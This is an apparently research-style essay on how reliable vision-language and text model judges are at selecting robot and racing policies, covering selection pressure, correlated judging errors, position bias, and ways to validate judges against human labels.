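One way to compare the two uses is by how much information the policy receives from the judge. Choosing one of five policies conveys at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, so the four rounds of a Gran Turismo run convey at most about nine bits, apart from the small influence of the filter. In RL-VLM-F, 20,000 labels can convey up to 20,000 bits. A policy can't learn the details of a judge's blind spots from nine bits, so selection can only favour a policy that already benefits from one.

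Selection also keeps the judge separate from training, so the judge can still reject a policy that exploits its coded reward. Once the judge supplies the reward, its approval is no longer independent evidence that the policy is good. Anyone who trains on a judge's preferences needs a different judge or a metric to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep.

However, selection pressure grows with every round. Suppose that the judge's scores for candidates follow a normal distribution. The best of five will be 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 will be 1.87 above it. Now suppose that a search tests 20 candidates in four rounds of five, and that each new round varies around the previous winner by the same amount. The final winner will be about 4.7 standard deviations above the starting average. Real searches will gain less, because many rewrites make a reward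 function worse.

Some of that gain may come from traits that the judge overrates. If the judge consistently overrates a trait, the reward code that produces it survives into the next round. Over many rounds, the search can therefore drift towards the judge's biases, even though no policy trains on its verdicts. A lucky verdict has no lasting effect on the reward code, because the next policies run in new races.

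Written feedback, such as GPT-5's in RDA, speeds this up. A page of criticism conveys far more than nine bits, including which changes the judge would prefer. Such a system still trains on code, so it can't exploit the judge at every step, but I expect its risks to fall between those of pure selection and those of a learned reward.

A reward model can average out random errors over thousands of labels, but a search that makes ten comparisons per round can discard its best policy because of one or two bad verdicts. Low optimization pressure also doesn't guarantee a good result, since most of the Gran Turismo agents broke the conduct limits when the VLM selected them without human comments.

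None of these studies used the same judge for both purposes on the same task, so the size of the difference is unknown. A direct test would collect a fixed number of verdicts from one judge, use them to train a reward model in one group of runs and to select policies in another, and have people compare the final policies. The most useful measurement would be the gap between the judge's and people's ratings over time. If training on preferences is riskier, that gap should grow faster in the runs that train a reward model.

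## How much judging error can selection tolerate?

Selection can tolerate a lot of random error if the judge compares each pair of policies many times, because repetition removes most of that error. With only one verdict per pair, a judge that is right 74% of the time would pick the best of three policies only 61% of the time. Repeating the comparisons can't correct a judge that consistently prefers the wrong policy.

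### One verdict per pair

In an invented example that can be solved exactly, a judge compares each pair of three policies once. The best policy wins each of its two comparisons with probability $p$, and the other two policies are evenly matched. The search keeps the policy with the most wins and breaks ties at random.

The best policy wins both comparisons with probability $p^2$, and the search then keeps it. It wins one and loses one with probability $2p(1-p)$. In half of those cases the rival that beat it loses to the other rival, so all three policies have one win and the best is chosen a third of the time. The total is

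$$p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{3}$$

The same method works for five policies, the number in each Gran Turismo round, with more cases to count:

| Accuracy on each pair | Picks the best of three | Picks the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 33% | 20% |
| 74% | 61% | 53% |
| 82% | 72% | 66% |

The Gran Turismo judge agreed with people 74% of the time, which suggests an accuracy of roughly 82%. At that accuracy, it would miss the best of five policies in about one round in three and pick the best in all four rounds of a run only about 20% of the time.

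Real policies aren't all equally hard to tell apart, so these figures are only a guide. But *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that text judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking out one correct run from several flawed ones than at telling it from a single flawed run.

An overall correlation can be even more misleading. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but it picked the best answer only 31.6% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general, which doesn't help to choose among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5's scores were also coarse, so most pairs of answers tied.

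### What repetition buys

If a judge is right 74% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts on a pair is right about 83% of the time, and the majority of nine about 94%. In the example, taking nine verdicts per pair raises the chance of picking the best of three policies from 61% to 91%, and the best of five from 53% to 89%.

Nine verdicts per pair would be practical in Gran Turismo. Each round would need 90 verdicts instead of ten, or up to 1,170 model requests instead of 130. The judge watches at most three minutes of each race, so recording eight more races per policy would take less than half an hour of driving, far less time than training takes. Ma and colleagues report that a full GT Sophy agent trains for about ten days on one A100 GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The policies in the search train for a fifth as long, which suggests about two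 days each.

However, the extra verdicts must be based on new evidence. Wang and colleagues ran R2S-Eval's judges at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, so repeating a question would add no information. Their repeated comparisons use different videos of the same two policies. In Gran Turismo, the same race represents a policy in all four of its comparisons, so one lucky race can produce four wrong verdicts. New races would average out both this luck and the judge's occasional errors.

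### When the same mistake comes back

Repeated verdicts can improve a judge with 74% accuracy if its errors are random. When it errs at random in 26% of comparisons, whichever policies it is comparing, a majority vote over nine verdicts per pair raises its accuracy to 94%. The vote leaves accuracy at 74% if the judge is always right about 74% of pairs and always wrong about the rest.

More comparisons can also make the wrong choice more likely. If a judge picks the better policy in a particular pair only 40% of the time, the majority of nine verdicts is right 27% of the time, and the majority of 99 about 2%.

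Tests on text suggest that much of the error repeats in this way. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same model for several verdicts on each item, at a setting that lets its answers vary. They then measured the correlation between its errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Under their fitted statistical model, with a correlation of 0.7, combining nine votes from a judge that is 74% accurate would raise accuracy to only about 75%.

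Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about the relation between two sentences to nine models from seven families, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. If the models had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that they are worth is

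$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models would never raise that above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

VLMs that watch videos may make more varied mistakes than these text judges, although FailBench's panel of three also gained little from voting. Repeating a question may also remove only some errors. In *Robots in the City* (2026), a study of how safe streets with robots seem, two VLMs chose between pairs of images and later saw the same pairs again in the same positions. They repeated their choice 93% and 94% of the time when comparing a delivery robot with a humanoid, where they had a clear favourite, but only 65% and 71% of the time when comparing a delivery robot with no robot, where they were much less decided.

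If judges of policies behave in the same way, repeating a comparison will mostly help when the two policies are close in quality, where a mistake matters little. A confident mistake about two very different policies will tend to recur with each repetition.

### Thousands of comparisons in R2S-Eval

R2S-Eval gives the best evidence of what repetition can achieve with VLM judges. Wang and colleagues ranked six policies using 500 to 2,000 comparisons per pair, then compared the rankings with success rates on the real robot. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of policy $i$, and $n$ is the number of policies, it is

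$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A perfect match gives a rank correlation of 1. If two adjacent policies in a ranking of six swap places, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/210$, or 0.943. Averaged across the different numbers of comparisons, two of the eight VLMs scored 1.000 and the other six scored 0.943, equivalent to one such swap.

This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because three of the policies were strong and the other three nearly always failed. A judge that could only tell the strong group from the weak one, and ordered the policies within each group at random, would average 0.77.

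The swap was usually at the top of the ranking, the part that matters for a search. In the strengths that Wang and colleagues list, five of the eight judges put the policy π0.5 above X-VLA, which had the highest success rate. X-VLA led by only 2.1 percentage points, or three successes in 140 trials, so the reference ranking could itself have these two in the wrong order, and a search that picked either would have done well.

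The judges' rankings on the LIBERO benchmark matched success rates less closely, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83. All eight judges placed X-VLA third, behind π0.5 and its older version, π0, although X-VLA succeeded slightly more often than π0.5. X-VLA trailed second place by 2 to 3 points on a scale where the six strengths add up to 100, while the 95% confidence intervals averaged only about 1.3 points wide. The gap was therefore not noise, and more comparisons would just have confirmed the order.

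I'm not sure this counts as an error. The prompt covers how the robot moves as well as whether it succeeds, and Wang and colleagues attribute π0.5's higher rank to better execution. The judges may have followed their instructions and still produced a ranking that someone interested only in success would reject. Human judgments of those policies would help settle this.

### Winning often with a lower average

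Even a judge that never makes a mistake can lead a search to the wrong policy. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, show this with three imaginary policies whose runs earn between 0 and 1:

| Policy | Score in each run | Average score | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.8 or 0.9, equally often | 0.85 | 50% |
| Erratic | 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0.70 | 70% |
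| Weak | 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 30% |

The erratic policy beats the steady one whenever it scores 1, which is 70% of the time. It also beats the weak one 70% of the time if a coin toss settles ties. The Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks the erratic policy first, although its average score is lower than the steady policy's. In simulations by Badithela and colleagues, the model's confidence in this ranking increased with more data. Each comparison records which run was better but not by how much, so adding comparisons cannot recover the size of the difference.

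Whether the order is wrong depends on the goal. Someone who needs one excellent run and can discard the failures might prefer the erratic policy, but a robot that works around people should be steady.

Racing has a more worrying version of the same problem. A driver might finish slightly ahead of a careful rival in 19 races out of 20 and cause a pile-up in the other. An accurate judge would prefer this driver in 95% of comparisons and rank it first. With one race per policy, as in Gran Turismo, the judge would probably never see the pile-up. It would need to watch 59 races to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Even then, the pile-up would count as a single lost comparison, the same as losing by a car's length.

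Badithela and colleagues recommend ranking robot policies by their average score instead. This works when each run has a score on a common scale, but sportsmanship has no such score. They accept that the Bradley-Terry model is often the best option when nobody can observe the quality of interest directly.

### Which mistakes are expensive

The cost of a wrong choice is the difference in quality between the best policy and the one selected. Suppose that a judge's score for each policy is its true quality $q$ plus an error $e$. If the judge picks policy $c$ when $b$ is the best, then $c$ must have scored at least as high as $b$, so

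$$q_b - q_c \le e_c - e_b$$

The loss can't exceed the difference between the judge's errors on those two policies.

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives a bound of this kind for learned simulators, which predict how well a policy would do. A larger pool of candidates gives the search more chances to find a policy that the simulator badly overrates, so the paper also tests whether it makes serious errors more likely. When the pool grew from 8 to 32 candidates, the average loss on a walking task rose from 0.047 to 0.083, although the simulator ranked about 90% of all pairs correctly. On a running task, where its ranking was more accurate, the loss was tiny and fell as the pool grew.

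The success lost to a judging error depends on how much the policies' success rates differ. In R2S-Eval, a judge that chose at random between X-VLA and π0.5 would lose about 1 percentage point of success on average. Choosing OpenVLA, which succeeded in 7.1% of real trials, would lose 58.6 points. A judge that chose OpenVLA once in 56 choices, and was otherwise right, would lose about as much on average as one that always chose at random between X-VLA and π0.5.

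Judges make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is large. When Landesberg had GPT-5 directly compare pairs of answers that it had scored equally, it was right 66.3% of the time when the gap was small and 94.1% when it was large. But if the large gap is ten times the small one, the judge's mistakes still lose more quality per comparison on the large gaps (an average of 0.59 times the small gap, compared with 0.34 on the small gaps). Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it weights every mistake equally.

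Comparing every pair of $N$ policies takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 190 for 20 policies. A knockout tournament needs only $N-1$ matches, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) points out, though its result depends on which policies are paired. With 20 policies, collecting nine verdicts in each of the 19 matches would take 171 comparisons, still fewer than judging every pair once. The best policy would have to win up to five matches. With a 94% chance of winning each, it would win all five about three-quarters of the time.

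AnyRank also saves trials, by no longer comparing a pair of policies once the evidence is clear and by leaving policies unranked when the evidence is too weak. In a test with four real robot policies, it needed about half as many trials for a full ranking as a standard method with the same error limit. However, it concentrates its trials on the policies that are hardest to separate. This suits a public leaderboard, but a search loses almost nothing by picking either of two nearly equal policies.

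The trials saved would be better used to look for serious violations, such as the pile-up in one race out of 20. This doesn't require comparing policies, so the number of checks grows only in proportion to $N$.

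## How should a VLM judge be tested before it replaces a metric?

People should label a sample of pairs from the search in which the judge will work, and the judge should agree with them about as often as they agree with each other. A single agreement rate isn't enough, because it can hide a judge that misses the worst violations. A fuller test has six steps:

1. Have at least two people label each pair in a random sample from the search. Accuracy on other videos says little about these policies, and a single label can't reveal disagreement.
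2. Measure how often people agree. If they rarely do, the task description is too vague to test any judge.
3. Break down the judge's results by difficulty and by type of violation. The average may be high only because most pairs were easy.
4. Swap the order of the rollouts. A verdict that changes with the order isn't about the behaviour.
5. Repeat the query. This shows how much of the judge's error is random and would shrink with more verdicts.
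6. Test again as the policies change, because a search produces behaviour that the first sample didn't contain.

### Labels and human agreement

A VLM judge's high published accuracy may not hold for unfamiliar robots and laboratories. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a VLM to recognise successful robot attempts and measured how often it scored a random success above a random failure. It did so 99.3% of the time for new attempts by a familiar type of robot, but 89.0% of the time for unfamiliar robots and laboratories. The original model reached 90.0% on the unfamiliar ones, so fine-tuning gave no advantage there.

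With 100 labelled pairs, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points. Quadrupling the sample halves the margin. If each rollout lasts three minutes, as in Gran Turismo, two people who each label all 100 pairs would watch 20 hours of video in total. This is nearly as much as REvolve's evaluators watched for a whole search, but one test can serve several searches of the same kind.

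The human labels used to test a judge need checking too. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports many errors in the human labels of existing benchmarks for VLM judges. Having a second person label each case exposes many of these errors, and a third can settle disagreements. A model shouldn't supply labels that people haven't provided. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people labelled only 15 of 54 test cases and a model labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is with a model, as the paper acknowledges.

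How many people should label each pair depends on how much they disagree. For *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated 800 videos of simulated robots from 1 to 5, and the correlation for a single rater was 0.82. If the correlation between two raters is $r_1$, the standard Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$r_k = \frac{k r_1}{1 + (k-1) r_1}$$

For $r_1 = 0.82$, this is 0.90 with two raters, 0.93 with three and 0.97 with eight, so two or three are enough. People may agree much less about sportsmanship. If $r_1$ were 0.4, it would be only 0.57 with two raters and 0.84 even with eight.

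### When 82% agreement means nothing

Suppose that people watch 100 races and mark 10 of them as unsportsmanlike. A judge also marks 10, but only one of these is among the 10 that people marked:

| | People: violation | People: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 1 | 9 |
| Judge: clean | 9 | 81 |

The judge agrees with people on 82% of the races, which is higher than the 74.1% in Gran Turismo. Yet a judge that marked 10 races at random would do just as well. It would agree with people on a violation in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of races and on a clean race in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

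$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0$$

Kappa matters most for violations, ties and scores, where one answer is often much more common than the others. For example, the fine-tuned judge in *GigaWorld-1* (2026) gave the same score as people to 88% of more than 5,000 robot videos, but its kappa was 0.73, even though that version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

Kappa adds little when the judge must choose between two rollouts shown in random order. A more demanding test is to compare the VLM with a trivial rule, such as preferring the car that finished ahead. If the rule agrees with people as often as the VLM does, the search doesn't need the VLM.

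### Finding enough violations

A random sample can contain too few rare violations to show whether the judge notices them. If one race in 50 includes a deliberate collision, 100 races will contain about two. The test therefore also needs a separate set of rollouts for each serious violation, which researchers can find through the simulator's log or stage themselves. If the judge catches all 30 examples in a set, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of similar cases.

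This set should also include clean rollouts that look similar, since a judge that reports a collision in every race would catch all 30. The results shouldn't count toward the overall agreement rate, because the examples aren't a random sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same true and false positive rates to correct a judge's results, and allows the rates to differ between groups of cases.

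### What happens when another model judges?

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the same five judges on order, repetition and agreement with people. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results, but later dropped a sixth judge. The judges compared answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

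| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Correlation with human ranking | Same verdict in both orders | Same result in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 85.8% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83.0% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 87.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89.4% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 78.5% | 80.7% |

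Han and Kim predicted that the median correlation between rankings (Kendall's tau) would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. With nine chatbots, a correlation of 0.89 means 2 of the 36 pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.17 means 15 are.

Consistency was a poor guide to agreement with people. Opus was the least affected by presentation order, but Haiku's ranking was closer to the human one. Flash-Lite gave the same result every time Han and Kim repeated a contest, yet its verdict depended on the order in 14% of contests, so these changes weren't random. Swapping the order and repeating contests can reveal a bad judge, but a judge that passes both tests may still disagree with people.

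A second judge can't replace human labels either. Human voters clearly preferred one chatbot in 23 pairings. Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified 22 of the winners and got the same one wrong. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairings and was right on seven. Requiring Luna and Haiku to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 pairings without a verdict. Without the human votes, nobody could tell whether two agreeing judges were both accurate or whether one was filtering out the other's errors.

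The human reference is also noisy, because each contest has only one vote and users may prefer the less accurate answer. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its low scores.

These figures probably don't carry over to video. In R2S-Eval, Wang and colleagues got nearly the same ranking from all eight VLMs, but half of their policies almost always failed. The choice of VLM probably matters more when the candidates are similar, as in a reward search. This is easy to check, because other VLMs can judge the same recordings. If the winner changes, people should decide which judge to trust. The provider may also update or retire the judge during a project, and the new version needs its own test.

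### When position bias hides a good judge

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results stops position bias from favouring any candidate. It can also make the judge look less sensitive to quality than it really is. A ranking method called *OSCAR*, unrelated to the model of the same name that generates robot videos, corrects for this. In its simplest form, the log-odds that judge $k$ prefers the first candidate, $a$, to the second, $b$, are

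$$\gamma_k (s_a - s_b) + \beta_k$$

where $s$ is a candidate's quality, $\gamma_k$ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and $\beta_k$ is its position bias. Let $D$ be how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good candidates than the second. If the analysis leaves out $\beta_k$, the estimated sensitivity for closely matched candidates shrinks by a factor of about

$$1 - D^2$$

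For a judge that picks the first of two equal candidates 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8 and the estimated sensitivity falls to 36% of its true value. Dropping judges with low estimated sensitivity might then discard one that can tell good from bad. On three of four text datasets, accounting for position changed which three judges would be dropped. On one dataset, it also moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, matching the ranking from human votes.

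The same mathematics applies to video, but the correction will often be small. The judges in R2S-Eval had only a slight position bias, and even if $D$ were 0.3 on near ties, the estimate would keep 91% of the true sensitivity. With a single judge and a balanced schedule, only the apparent gaps between policies should change, not their order. OSCAR is therefore most useful for combining several judges with strong biases. It also adjusts for the length of text responses, which could matter in R2S-Eval because the final verdict compares two written descriptions.

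#### Weighting a panel

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to weight several judges without human labels. The probability that judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k\right)}$$

and the fit estimates each judge's $\sigma_k$ along with the strengths. A judge with a small $\sigma_k$ separates candidates sharply and has more influence. On text, this ranked candidates better than a plain average of the judges, and the weights closely tracked how rarely each judge contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

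Counting these circles is also a way to check a VLM judge using only its own verdicts. Five policies form ten groups of three, and random verdicts would produce 2.5 circles on average. However, a single wrong verdict can create three circles, as it does in the worked example of the Bradley-Terry model, so this check needs many rounds of verdicts.

A judge can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. One that always prefers the faster car would never produce a circular ranking, so it could get a large weight on a panel meant to judge sportsmanship. Human labels are a safer basis for the weights. They also show whether the panel is worth running, since Kohli found that nine text judges were only about as useful as two independent ones.

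### Correcting verdicts with a small human sample

If a judge has compared two policies many times, a small human sample can correct its overall result. The method is prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose that a judge prefers policy A in 70% of 1,000 pairs. On another 100 pairs, drawn at random from the same pool, the judge prefers A in 68% and people prefer it in 58%. The judge overstates A's share by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is

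$$0.70 - (0.68 - 0.58) = 0.60$$

In general, let $f$ be 1 when the judge prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for people. With $N$ unlabelled pairs $\tilde{X}_i$ and $n$ labelled pairs $X_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i) - Y_i\right)$$

and its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

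where the two variances are those of the judge's error and of its verdicts. This margin depends on how often the judge and people agree on individual pairs, which the percentages above don't reveal:

| Method | Estimate for A | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 58% | ±9.7 points |
| Correction, judge agrees on 74 of 100 pairs | 60% | ±10.2 points |
| Same judge, weight of 0.44 | 59% | ±8.7 points |
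| Correction, judge agrees on 90 of 100 pairs | 60% | ±6.5 points |

At roughly the Gran Turismo agreement rate, the basic correction is slightly less precise than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. With the best weight, the 100 labels in this example are as informative as about 124 labels would be without the judge. With a judge that agrees on 90 pairs, they are as informative as about 220, even without the weight.

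*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied the weighted method to Bradley-Terry strengths, using human votes on 20 chatbots and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The method gave estimates as precise as 20% to 25% more human votes would have given. Its guarantee depends on drawing the labelled pairs at random, so it would fail if people labelled only the most interesting pairs.

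Judgments of video can also need correction. In *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, Zhu and Gligorić (2026) had models label the sentiment of characters in clips from the television series *Friends*. The most accurate set-up, which used only the dialogue, indicated that main characters were less likely than supporting ones to express negative sentiment. Human labels showed the opposite. The correction restored the right direction, but its interval was too wide to settle the question. Zhu and Gligorić used separate human labels to choose a set-up and to correct its results, so that a set-up chosen partly by chance wouldn't bias the correction. A search that uses human labels to improve a judge's prompt should also keep them separate from the labels used for correction.

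*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) used this method with a simulator in place of the judge and real trials in place of human labels. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% for one policy, where the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and by over 20% for another, where it was 0.59. There was no reduction when the correlation was near zero.

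The correction applies to an average over many comparisons and can't fix errors in individual verdicts. It could improve the final comparison of two policies, or a ranking based on thousands of verdicts, like R2S-Eval's. It can't help much within a Gran Turismo round, where the judge compares each pair of policies only once.

### Testing again as the policies change

*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly retrain a policy on episodes a judge approves. It adds a second judge that the training process can't see or influence. In one round of a simulated robot task, the new policy often failed while holding the object at the edge of the basket, which looks like a success. The system's own judge approved 65 of the policy's 196 failures.

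Replacing that judge with an existing model didn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues tried four general VLMs and one specialist reward model on the same failures, and three of the five approved more of them than that judge had. Qwen3-VL-32B approved only 3% of the failures, but it recognised just 69% of the real successes across the recorded episodes.

In a driving test, even a judge that made no errors on the system's own data would have kept 8 of 15 new policies, all of which did worse in a city they hadn't trained on. A search should therefore also reserve some tracks or starting positions for the final test.

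Huang and colleagues used a sequential test to decide whether to keep each new policy. The test compares the old and new policies under one condition after another and can stop at any time. An ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if someone checks it after every comparison and stops when the result suits them. The sequential test is designed to keep the chance of accepting a worse policy below 5% whenever it stops. On 76 pairs of driving policies, it accepted 11 of the 12 real improvements and none of the 59 new policies that were worse.

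Their hidden judge was a true score. Sportsmanship has no true score, so people would have to serve as the hidden judge. Labelling 20 new pairs per round would give a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, enough to detect a collapse in the VLM judge's accuracy but not a gradual decline. Detecting a decline would require pooling labels from the same round across several searches.

### Limits for what can be measured

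A search can combine a metric with a VLM. It can set state-based limits on whatever the simulator measures well, such as time in contact with other cars, and use the VLM to compare only the policies that pass. Different judges, preferably people, then evaluate the final policy, which avoids the circular evaluation in RDA.

Ma and colleagues applied their two conduct limits in Gran Turismo only after the search had finished. Applying them in every round would have stopped the VLM from choosing a policy that exceeded a limit when one within both limits was available. It would also have shown when all five policies were over the limits, which pairwise verdicts can't show.

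Setting these limits brings back some metric design, because someone still has to decide how much contact is too much, which is part of what made sportsmanship hard to write down. But a few limits are much easier to write than a complete score, because designers don't have to decide how many seconds of contact are worth one finishing place, or rank two acceptable policies. They can also take the thresholds from examples, as Ma and colleagues did with five copies of GT Sophy. That required two numbers, while the driving metric in REvolve had ten constants.

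The reply is weaker for violations that nobody anticipated or that the log records badly. A limit on contact time does not distinguish a deliberate shove from a light brush of the same length, and a search can settle on policies that stay just below the limit. Loose limits that reject only clear violations are less likely to exclude good policies, but they leave borderline cases to the VLM, so the human labels should cover those cases most thoroughly.
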